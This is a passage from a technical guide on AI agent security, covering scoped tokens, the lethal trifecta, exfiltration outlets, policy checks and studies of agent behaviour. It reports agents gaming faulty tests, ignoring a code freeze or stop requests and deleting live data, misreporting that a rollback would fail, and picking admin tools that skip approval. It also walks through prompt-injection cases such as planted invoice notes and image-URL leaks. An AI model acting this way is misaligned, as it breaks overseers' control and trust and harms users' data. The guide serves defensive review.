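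The fix is to narrow the authority each time an agent passes it on. For the shop customer with the cracked $12 mug, the coordinator's token covers that customer's ticket and order, with refunds of up to $100. The sub-agent that summarises the complaint can only read the ticket. The sub-agent that arranges the refund can only refund up to $12 on that order, once. Neither can pass on more authority than it received. If the complaint contains a hidden demand for $100, the summariser can't issue the refund because it has no permission to do so.

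A central broker can enforce this by issuing a narrower token for each subtask, as in the design that *Delegation Without Trust* tested. Agents can also narrow some tokens themselves. Surapani and colleagues discuss macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can add restrictions to. Each new signature is calculated from the previous signature and the text of the added restriction. The holder passes on only the new signature, and the recipient can't work backwards to the stronger token. The service that issued the original token repeats the calculation from its own secret key to check that nobody removed a restriction.

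The service also has to be able to check the restrictions. A payment service that has no record of tickets can't enforce "only for this ticket". Surapani and colleagues describe shrinking authority as an intuition shared by a few early sources, and none of the frameworks they reviewed enforced capabilities along the whole chain from user to tool. They also list revocation across several agents as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, short lifetimes are the simplest way to ensure that a sub-agent's token doesn't stay valid long after the job ends.

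### Orders from another agent

Sub-agents usually get instructions from other agents, so builders tend to treat any message from an agent as a legitimate order. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns about this implicit trust. In one of its scenarios, other agents come to rely on a purchasing agent with broad access. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in that agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

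AppOmni demonstrated a similar problem in ServiceNow in 2025, separate from the shared secret. A user with few rights hid instructions in the description of a ticket. When an administrator ran an agent to categorise tickets, including this one, the agent recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on at the time.

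Both agents had the administrator's rights because ServiceNow's agents run with the rights of whoever starts them unless configured otherwise. The product also put agents on the same channel into one team by default and let them find each other. ServiceNow clarified its documentation and told AppOmni that the behaviour was intentional. AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring such agents, recommends smaller teams so that a harmless agent can't call a powerful one. A token limited to the one ticket the administrator wanted categorised would also have blocked the copying.

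Structured messages make it harder for a stranger's text to travel between agents. The shop's `ask_warehouse_agent` tool accepts any sentence, including one that the model copied from an email. A safer version accepts only messages like this:

`{"action": "check_stock", "order": 5821}`

The warehouse agent's harness can reject any action that isn't on its list and any order number that isn't numeric. Delegation Risk Framework gives the example of an instruction from one component to another to "prioritize the important tasks", which is ambiguous and hard to check. The paper replaces it with an instruction that lists the task numbers, a priority and a deadline.

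Some subtasks need free text, such as a complaint that one agent asks another to summarise. The harness can put this text in a separate field, but the second model may still follow instructions inside it. An agent can also send a well-formed request for something it has no right to, so the receiving side has to check the sender's token as well as the format. A digital signature proves which agent sent a message, but the agent may have been following instructions in a stranger's email.

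### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also lead each other to break rules without giving orders. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke those rules to pass the faulty test.

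When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

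In the later experiments, Vaid planted the cheat and varied the information recorded about it. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and 68% of the time when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Rejecting bad work doesn't stop other agents from learning from it. Deleting it from the record might, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

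Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record showed the cheat as officially accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

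The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold in other settings. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may be very different for other tasks, such as refunds.

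When the cheating agent recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. The working code and the label "accepted" had far more influence than the recommendation, so these experiments don't show that agents simply believe their peers. Vaid also didn't compare requests from other agents with requests from users. A team that wants to know which its own model trusts more will have to test it.

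A reviewer should treat shared records, code repositories and team memories as channels through which agents influence each other. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after the work passes hidden tests.

### Two users, one log entry and one subtask

The first test is to send the agent the same request from two users with different access rights. In a test copy of the system, the reviewer creates a document containing an invented fact, such as an unlikely date for the spring sale, and lets only one user open it. That user asks about the sale first, so that the test can also catch leaks through a shared cache or memory. If the second user learns the date, the agent is a confused deputy.

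If the model declines to answer the second user, the reviewer should still check the document service's log. The service fails the test if it released the document and relied on the model to withhold it. The reviewer then removes the first user's access and repeats that user's request to see how long the old permission lasts. The Australian guidance warns about permissions that a system checks only at startup.

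In the second test, the reviewer traces one action back to a person. The reviewer picks a real refund from the payment service's log, preferably one that a sub-agent issued, and tries to find the tool call, the agent and the person or schedule that started the job. If the log lists only the service account, the reviewer may have to match times, which fails when two $40 refunds went out in the same minute. An easy partial fix is for the harness to attach a run number to every request and record whose run it was. This makes actions traceable but doesn't narrow anyone's access. The agent must not be able to edit those records. In another of the Australian guidance's scenarios, an agent that updates software deletes firewall logs because an insider asked it to and its permissions allowed it.

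The third test compares the permissions on a sub-agent's token with what its subtask needs, as in the inventory. A plain script then uses the token to try something the subtask doesn't require. For example, an attempt to refund a dummy order with the summariser's token should fail. The script should also try to read the coordinator's credentials, since a narrow token does little to limit a sub-agent that can also get the broad one. Permissions that look harmless for each sub-agent may still be dangerous in combination, so the combination needs a separate check.

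To test whether a sub-agent complies more readily with the coordinator than with users, the reviewer can send it the same forbidden but harmless request 20 times as a user and 20 times as the coordinator. If it complies more often with the coordinator, an attacker who deceives the coordinator can more easily get the sub-agent to carry out forbidden requests. The service behind the tool should check the token even if the sub-agent refuses all 40 requests.

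## Finding agents that combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send it out

An agent can pass all the earlier checks and still leak secrets, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the shop's owner has an assistant that reads incoming mail, opens the company's files and loads web pages. A stranger emails it instructions to look up the supplier prices and load a page from the stranger's web server, with the prices in the page's address. If the assistant does this, the stranger can read the prices in the server's log, although nobody gave the assistant permission to send anything.

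The stranger could steal the prices only because the assistant had access to the mail, the files and the web. The mail carried the stranger's instructions, the files contained the prices, and the web access gave the assistant a way to send them out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that someone could use to steal the data. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, because nobody knows a completely reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

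This combination usually arises when an agent is connected to several tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that can send data out. Only two servers had all three, so a reviewer who approves servers one at a time will rarely see the problem.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turned the idea into a limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: "process untrustworthy inputs", "have access to sensitive systems or private data", and "change state or communicate externally". If a task needs all three and the agent can't start afresh with an empty context, it should not run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable means of validation.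 Meta adapted the name from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes that rule, which tells programmers to pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses an agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete the customer database but can't send anything out. Meta's rule includes that agent, because the database is a sensitive system and deleting it changes state. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the extension but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent with only those two properties has no access to any system that matters, for example because it runs in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label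 to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the reviewer now has to decide which systems matter. An agent that posts insults on a public comment page in the company's name does harm even though the page contains no secrets.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo its effect on a session, because a secret the model has read stays in the conversation. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count every property an agent has had since the session began, pass those properties on to its sub-agents, and treat the session as over only when the harness discards the conversation. Their rule is stricter than Meta's, which lets an agent browse the web and then open internal systems if the harness permanently switches off its communication first. Meta's rule seems reasonable as protection against data theft, provided the harness blocks every way to send data out. But the untrusted web text is still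 in the conversation, so the agent must also be unable to damage the internal systems.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted text and can change production systems. That agent complies with the rule, but it could still delete a database by mistake, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Outlets that nobody counted

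EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025, could leak data without an explicit send function. Copilot answered questions using the user's mail and files, so an outsider's email could enter the model's input together with confidential documents. The answer could then include an image whose web address contained text from those documents. The user's software loaded the image without a click from the user, which sent the text to the outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

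A related leak appeared in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside websites (Willison, 2026). Opening such an email sent a request to an attacker's server, and that request could include a link for downloading the user's files without a login.

Willison has collected many such cases, and the outlets vary widely:

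| Product | How data could leave | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce AgentForce (2025) | An image from a trusted web domain that had expired, so anyone could register it | Salesforce corrected its list and restricted outbound links |
| Notion (2025) | A search query that contained a web address | Willison suggested accepting only ordinary search terms |
| Google Antigravity (2025) | A site on the default allowlist where anyone can record incoming requests | Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working on |
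| Claude's chat (2026) | The order in which the agent followed links on an attacker's page | Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched |

Claude's web tool already refused addresses that the model had composed itself. The attacker's page got around this by offering a link for each letter, and the links the agent chose spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

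An agent can leak private data even when it sends only to approved destinations. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) asked a coding agent to upload a status report to an approved service, and the agent also received an injected instruction to include a secret. A program that checked only the destination delivered the secret with the report. When they blocked any message containing a complete line from the secrets file, two attacks still succeeded by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

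Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three parts to remove, since an agent that can't read private data or outside text is often not much use. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Users lose some features, and an injected instruction can still make an answer wrong.

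### Splitting the agent and fixing the plan

Some agents need all three parts, but builders can restructure these agents so that untrusted text never reaches the privileged component. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that apply the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

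The simplest pattern is a chatbot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending customers a link to their last order, and never reads the results. Another pattern removes the customer's words once they are no longer needed. If someone asks for a car quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount, the harness turns the request into a database query and deletes the message before the model writes its reply.

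A more capable design has a separate model read the untrusted text. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. A fresh sub-agent with no files and no network reads each report and answers only whether it describes a fault in a particular component. An ordinary program then reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the main agent sees only that word. A malicious report can cause a wrong answer but can't give the main agent an instruction. The same idea works for many documents, for example by having an isolated model decide whether each file is an invoice.

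If the main agent needs more than a one-word answer, the builder can use the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, so the privileged model can call a tool to send a message to the address in `$VAR$` without receiving the address itself. An ordinary program fills in the address just before the message is sent. The pattern's weakness is that the untrusted text may have supplied an attacker's address.

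Builders can also make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the agent commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. A fifth pattern combines this with the dual-model design by having the planning model write the whole task as a short program.

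These designs all limit what the agent can do. A fixed plan doesn't suit a support agent whose next step depends on what the customer wrote, and a yes-or-no answer can't convey a complicated complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept these limits because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### Tracking where each value came from

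CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with the attacker's address in `$VAR$`. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model turns the user's request into restricted Python code, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the code and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. In the shop, the supplier prices might be labelled "staff only". The interpreter would then block any call that sent them to an address taken from a stranger's email, however convincing the email was.

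According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with this protection, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent solved.

Later tests show how much CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that forge data instead of giving instructions, for example by making the quarantined model extract the wrong value. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no tracking, and 23.1% with ordinary tracking. A strict mode reduced this to 0% by also tracking implicit flows, in which an untrusted value influences the program's path without being copied. Complete policies are much harder to write for real systems, according to the paper.

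*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that with policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The paper also describes a case that no tracking can settle. When the user asks the agent to make a payment as a document directs, the recipient has to come from the document, so the recipient's label can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. *PACE* (2026) notes that a similar design called RTBAS asks the user when its automatic checks can't determine whether a step is safe.

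### Agents that are safe alone and dangerous together

The three parts can be spread across several agents. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Only the email agent reads suppliers' mail, and it has no other tool. A coordinator maintains the bank's list of payees, and other agents check invoices, approve payments and make them. The team runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose protections have been mathematically proven. The kernel refuses any tool call that the design doesn't list.

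Alhindi checked the team in three steps that a reviewer can copy:

1. List what each agent can do, and mark whether each tool returns untrusted input, returns private data or changes something.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one agent can pass text to another, including through a tool that one writes to and the other reads.
3. Follow the arrows from every source of untrusted input and every source of private data. The team breaks the Rule of Two if both reach an agent that can change something or send data out.

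Each of the five agents followed the rule on its own, but four of them broke it when they worked as a team. Email text reached the coordinator through other agents' messages, and the approval and payment agents through a shared ledger where the invoice agent wrote notes.

To test this, Alhindi sent the team a genuine-looking invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No payment went to the attacker, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The agents used gpt-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. A current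 one may follow the note less often, but with the original email agent, the note could still get the account changed.

Applying least privilege to each agent helps but doesn't stop every attack. On two groups of AgentDojo tasks, giving the agent only the functions its task needed cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%. The attacks that still succeeded all used functions the task needed, and about half of them paid the attacker through the function the agent needed to pay a bill.

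### Scoring combinations of permissions

A company with dozens of agents has to decide which links to examine first. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a method that needs only a description of the company's resources, permissions and approval rules. It arranges the resources in a tree of departments and calculates a distance between any two of them:

`distance = sensitivity × 2^-(2D + 1)`

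D is the depth of the smallest department that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. Sensitivity runs from 1 for ordinary data to 2 for the most sensitive. In Parisel's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1, so a pair of resources from those two departments with a sensitivity of 1.75 scores 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. If the two resources share only the whole company, the score is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88.

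The method links two agents if their permissions together span at least a distance that the company chooses, and if either they can message each other or one can write something the other reads. It then searches the links for dangerous arrangements. In one, an agent that requests access to a release also writes the evidence that the approving agent reads. Each agent stays within the company's limit for a single agent, so checking them separately would miss the problem.

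A positive result shows that the permissions could combine in this way, but Parisel says it doesn't show whether data actually flows along the path, whether one agent can command another, or whether anyone has exploited it. The method also treats reading a record and deleting it as zero distance apart, and its results depend on the accuracy of the descriptions people supply.

It has no label for untrusted input, which is its main weakness for finding a trifecta. The threshold can also hide real channels. In Parisel's example, it drops the link from the approving agent back to the requesting one because the resources involved are close together in the tree. An attacker can use a short link as easily as a long one, so the score is better for deciding which links to review first than for declaring a link safe.

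### Attacks and accidents in the record

Practitioners rank prompt injection first even though few incidents have been recorded. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible but hard to test, because either strong defences or a shortage of attackers would keep the number of recorded incidents low.

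Evidence about the defences is mixed. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks researchers showed them, usually by closing the outlet, which supports OWASP. But in 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. If companies relied mainly on filters like these, the short list is probably partly due to a lack of determined attackers.

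Another view is that accidents currently matter more than attacks. The PocketOS and Kiro deletions happened without an attacker. OWASP notes that misinformation, false output that people or programs act on, is among the top threats by number of incidents. Even Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet used it to steal millions of dollars.

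Newer models may also resist injection better. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where software decides which actions can run without asking the user. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios. Even if all 720 had been independent, attacks that succeed 0.4% of the time would all fail in about 6% of such tests, and a real attacker can try thousands of times. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode would stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of setting up a project.

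Accidents have probably caused most of the damage so far, so narrowing credentials should usually come first, because it limits the harm from both accidents and attacks. Preventing an agent from combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send it out helps mainly against attacks. It is still worth doing, because a successful attack can expose everything the agent can read, and an attacker can repeat it against every customer of the same product.

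### Tracing the paths on a diagram

The reviewer draws a data-flow diagram with a box for every model, tool and data store, and an arrow wherever text, including error messages and tool descriptions, can pass from one to another. The reviewer then marks every input that an outsider can write to, every store of private data, every channel that can send data out, and every tool that can change something.

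Memory needs particular care because an agent both stores data in it and reads it as input. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how an injected instruction could alter the memory files of the assistant OpenClaw and so survive a restart. On the diagram, anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text is also untrusted, even if the agent writes it to an internal file.

The shop's support agent still has all three properties after the earlier repairs, since it reads tickets, opens customer records and sends email. But it can open only the record of the customer on the ticket and reply only to that customer, so a malicious ticket can't make it send one customer's data to another, provided the shop confirms who wrote the ticket. The reviewer should record the exception and the reason for it, and still examine the refund tool, which can make changes without sending any data.

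Suppose the support agent also writes free-text case notes, and a second agent reads these notes and the sales figures to write a weekly email to suppliers. The diagram shows that text from a customer's ticket can reach the second agent through the notes, even though that agent seems to read only internal text. The second agent also has the sales figures and can email outsiders.

Some outlets won't appear in the tool list. The reviewer should look for these in particular:

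- images, link previews and anything else that the user's screen loads automatically
- links that a user might click
- search queries and web addresses that the model can compose or choose
- comments, issues and pull requests in public projects
- messages to the user's own inbox, if they can contain outside images
- allowlisted sites where strangers can open an account or read a log

A simple test can confirm some of these outlets without involving the model. In a test copy of the system, the reviewer handwrites a reply that includes an image from a server they control, and has the harness display it. If the server logs a request, images are an outlet. For tools that send data, the reviewer can put an invented secret in a message and check what arrives. Singh and Srinivasa measured leaks this way because a safeguard's log may show a blocked request even though the data got out by another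 route. Their automatic check missed three leaks in one set of runs, so the reviewer should also look for encoded or partial copies.

The shop could break the path through the case notes by replacing the free text with a few fixed categories, such as "late delivery" or "damaged item", and having the harness reject anything else. The weekly email would lose some detail, but a person who needs it could still open the ticket.

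## Finding rules that exist only in the prompt

The shop's repair to the case notes works because the harness rejects any note outside the fixed categories. A builder in a hurry might instead have told the agent in its prompt to use only those categories. The agent would usually comply, so the two designs would look the same until the agent wrote a note that broke the rule.

The anti-pattern is a rule that exists only in the prompt while the agent's tools and credentials allow what the rule forbids. A common example is "never touch production", given to an agent whose login can delete the production database. Such a rule takes seconds to write, needs no new code and works in the demonstration. Many rules do belong in the prompt because ordinary code can't check them, such as a rule that replies must be polite. The mistake is to leave a rule there when code could enforce it and breaking it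 would do serious damage.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

If an agent's database login lacks permission to delete, the database rejects every deletion, whatever the model produces. An instruction in the prompt not to delete only makes deletion attempts less likely, and other parts of the model's input can outweigh it. If the prompt also tells the agent to finish the job, and the permitted method keeps failing, the agent may try the forbidden one.

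The model can also misread the rule. "Production" is clear to the person who wrote it, but the name of a storage volume may not reveal which system uses it. The PocketOS agent reported afterwards that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. If so, it may have treated the deletion as allowed by its instructions.

Injected text can also contradict a rule. A stranger might claim in an email that a freeze on changes ended this morning, and the model can't reliably tell whether the sender had the authority to end it.

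A rule can also disappear during compaction, when a harness replaces the older messages in a conversation with a summary. Many harnesses do this when a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once. A rule in the system prompt should survive because the harness usually resends that prompt with every call, but a rule that the user typed during the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

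### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. Fortune reported that month that the agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

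The agent told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier state would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The agent also said in a confession that it had panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is weak evidence of the cause. The deletion is better evidence because it shows that neither the platform nor the database enforced the freeze against the agent.

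Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. An agent that works in development and has no production login can't delete live data, whether or not anyone has declared a freeze. Replit also began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking their code. A reviewer would want to know whether this mode removes the agent's tools or only tells the model not to use them.

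### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", in an instruction quoted by Willison. The agent began deleting messages without asking. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it went on running commands. A comment in its code read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that she had to run to the computer to stop it.

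Yue blamed compaction. The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox, but she said her real inbox was so large that the harness summarised the conversation, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet.

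Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman reports that the agents deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that an agent reportedly tried to delete emails. All these reports rest on Yue's own posts. They agree that the agent could delete mail and that only a one-sentence instruction prohibited it from doing so.

The weeks of successful testing are the most useful part of the story for a reviewer. The small test inbox never triggered compaction, so no amount of testing on it could have revealed the problem. A login that could read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented deletion in both inboxes. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also text that the model could act on or ignore. A stop button has to halt the harness, because the harness runs the tool calls.

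### Stronger tools than the task needs

Both incidents are single cases, but *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measured a related tendency under controlled conditions. This is the paper cited earlier, which found that 6 of 11 models often picked needlessly powerful tools. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios contained a task and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task on its own.

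The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeded. The powerful tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. In one scenario, Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to enrol a student in a biology course. When its first tool returned a message to retry, the model instead called an administrator's tool that skipped the enrolment rules.

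Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Most models erred most often by taking administrator rights or bypassing a validation or approval process. They were least likely to extend an action to more users or systems than the task involved.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool from the start in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed. So 48 of its 53 over-privileged choices followed an error, and a team that tests its agent only while every service is running will miss most of them.

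General safety training didn't solve this. The researchers tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests:

| | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score, before and after | 67.4% → 10.5% | 41.9% → 6.7% |
| Over-privileged choices, before and after | 68.8% → 62.5% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Refusing a harmful task is evidently a different skill from choosing the tool with fewer permissions for a harmless one. Telling models in the prompt to prefer minimal permissions helped, but less so once the ordinary tools started failing. Training aimed at this habit worked better. The researchers showed models examples of patient retrying, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools. This cut the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B, the largest model they trained, made the over-privileged choice from 64.9% to 27.0%, with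 almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

The benchmark used only simulated tools and temporary failures, whereas switching tools can be sensible during a real outage. Its default prompt also allowed the agent to try other tools after a failure, and no rule prohibited the powerful ones. The results therefore measure a preference for powerful tools, and a model might avoid them more often if a rule explicitly banned them.

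### Showing the agent how powerful each tool is

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether agents choose tools better when they know how much power each one has (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). In October, they ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label to every tool description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried a least-privilege instruction, the label and instruction together, and a control label that gave only the tool's response time.

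Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the Qwen models they tested, shows the pattern most clearly:

| Share of scenarios | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |

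The labels halved the problem by the benchmark's own measure, shown in the first row, but the second row is less encouraging. With labels alone, the model often tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, although a second call to any of the ordinary ones would have worked. Labels and instruction together did much better, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. That is a worthwhile improvement for a few lines of text, but it doesn't come close to restricting the model to ordinary tools.

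The control label did not reduce over-privileged choices on any of the eight models, so the effect came from the information about privilege. In smaller tests on two models, labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the scores were random. This makes them practical, since nobody will score every tool perfectly. It also means a model may follow a wrong label, so an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could label a dangerous tool as low-privilege. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but don't replace it.

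Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, made an over-privileged choice in only 1.5% of scenarios without any help, but a tool call succeeded in only 19.9%. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but it might frustrate a user waiting for a routine update.

Neither study shows how the newest models behave. The newest Claude model tested in the October experiment was Sonnet 4.6, although the experiment used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels. Results also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study but 12.9% in October, and in many of the October runs it called tools that didn't exist. A team should run a similar test on its own model and harness before relying on either figure.

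### Following one call through a policy check

The repair is to put the rule in a policy check. Suppose the shop's model again tries to refund $95 for the cracked $12 mug. The shop could write its refund rules like this:

```
forbid issue_refund when amount <= 0
allow  issue_refund when order == ticket.order
                     and amount <= 100
                     and amount <= paid - refunded
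```

The call then goes through five steps:

1. **Identity.** The harness attaches the names of the agent and the customer and the number of the ticket. It takes these from its own records, so the model can't change them. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* likewise recommends passing along the identities of both the agent and the user.
2. **Rule.** The check finds the rules for `issue_refund`. If there were none, it would refuse the call.
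3. **Arguments.** The order matches the ticket and $95 is under the $100 cap. But the customer paid $12 and has had no earlier refund, so the last condition fails.
4. **Decision.** No "allow" rule fits, so the check refuses. It returns the reason as text, and the model can try again with $12.
5. **Log.** The check records the call, the version of the rules and the decision in a place where the agent can't edit them.

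The "forbid" rule comes first because a refund of minus five dollars would satisfy every condition in the "allow" rule. The check should also read the refunded total and record the new refund as one operation, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass.

Builders shouldn't assume that their framework checks whether each tool call is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let a builder choose which tools an agent has, but don't check individual calls by default. An agent with `issue_refund` could call it for any order and any amount.

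The check also has to cover every route to the payment service. If the agent kept `run_shell` and could find the payment key, it could send the refund without the check. Refusals make leftover tools more dangerous, because an agent whose request is refused may look for a more powerful tool. The builder should therefore remove leftover tools before turning the check on, and write refusal messages that explain what would be acceptable.

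### Who writes the rules

Two short rules are enough for refunds in a shop whose agent does the same job all day, but a general assistant gets a new task with every request, and nobody can write rules for every task in advance. Three research systems address this problem in different ways.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary to a chat service, so the model proposes rules for those tools too. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. A change that only narrows the rules, such as restricting chat messages to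 one recipient, takes effect automatically.

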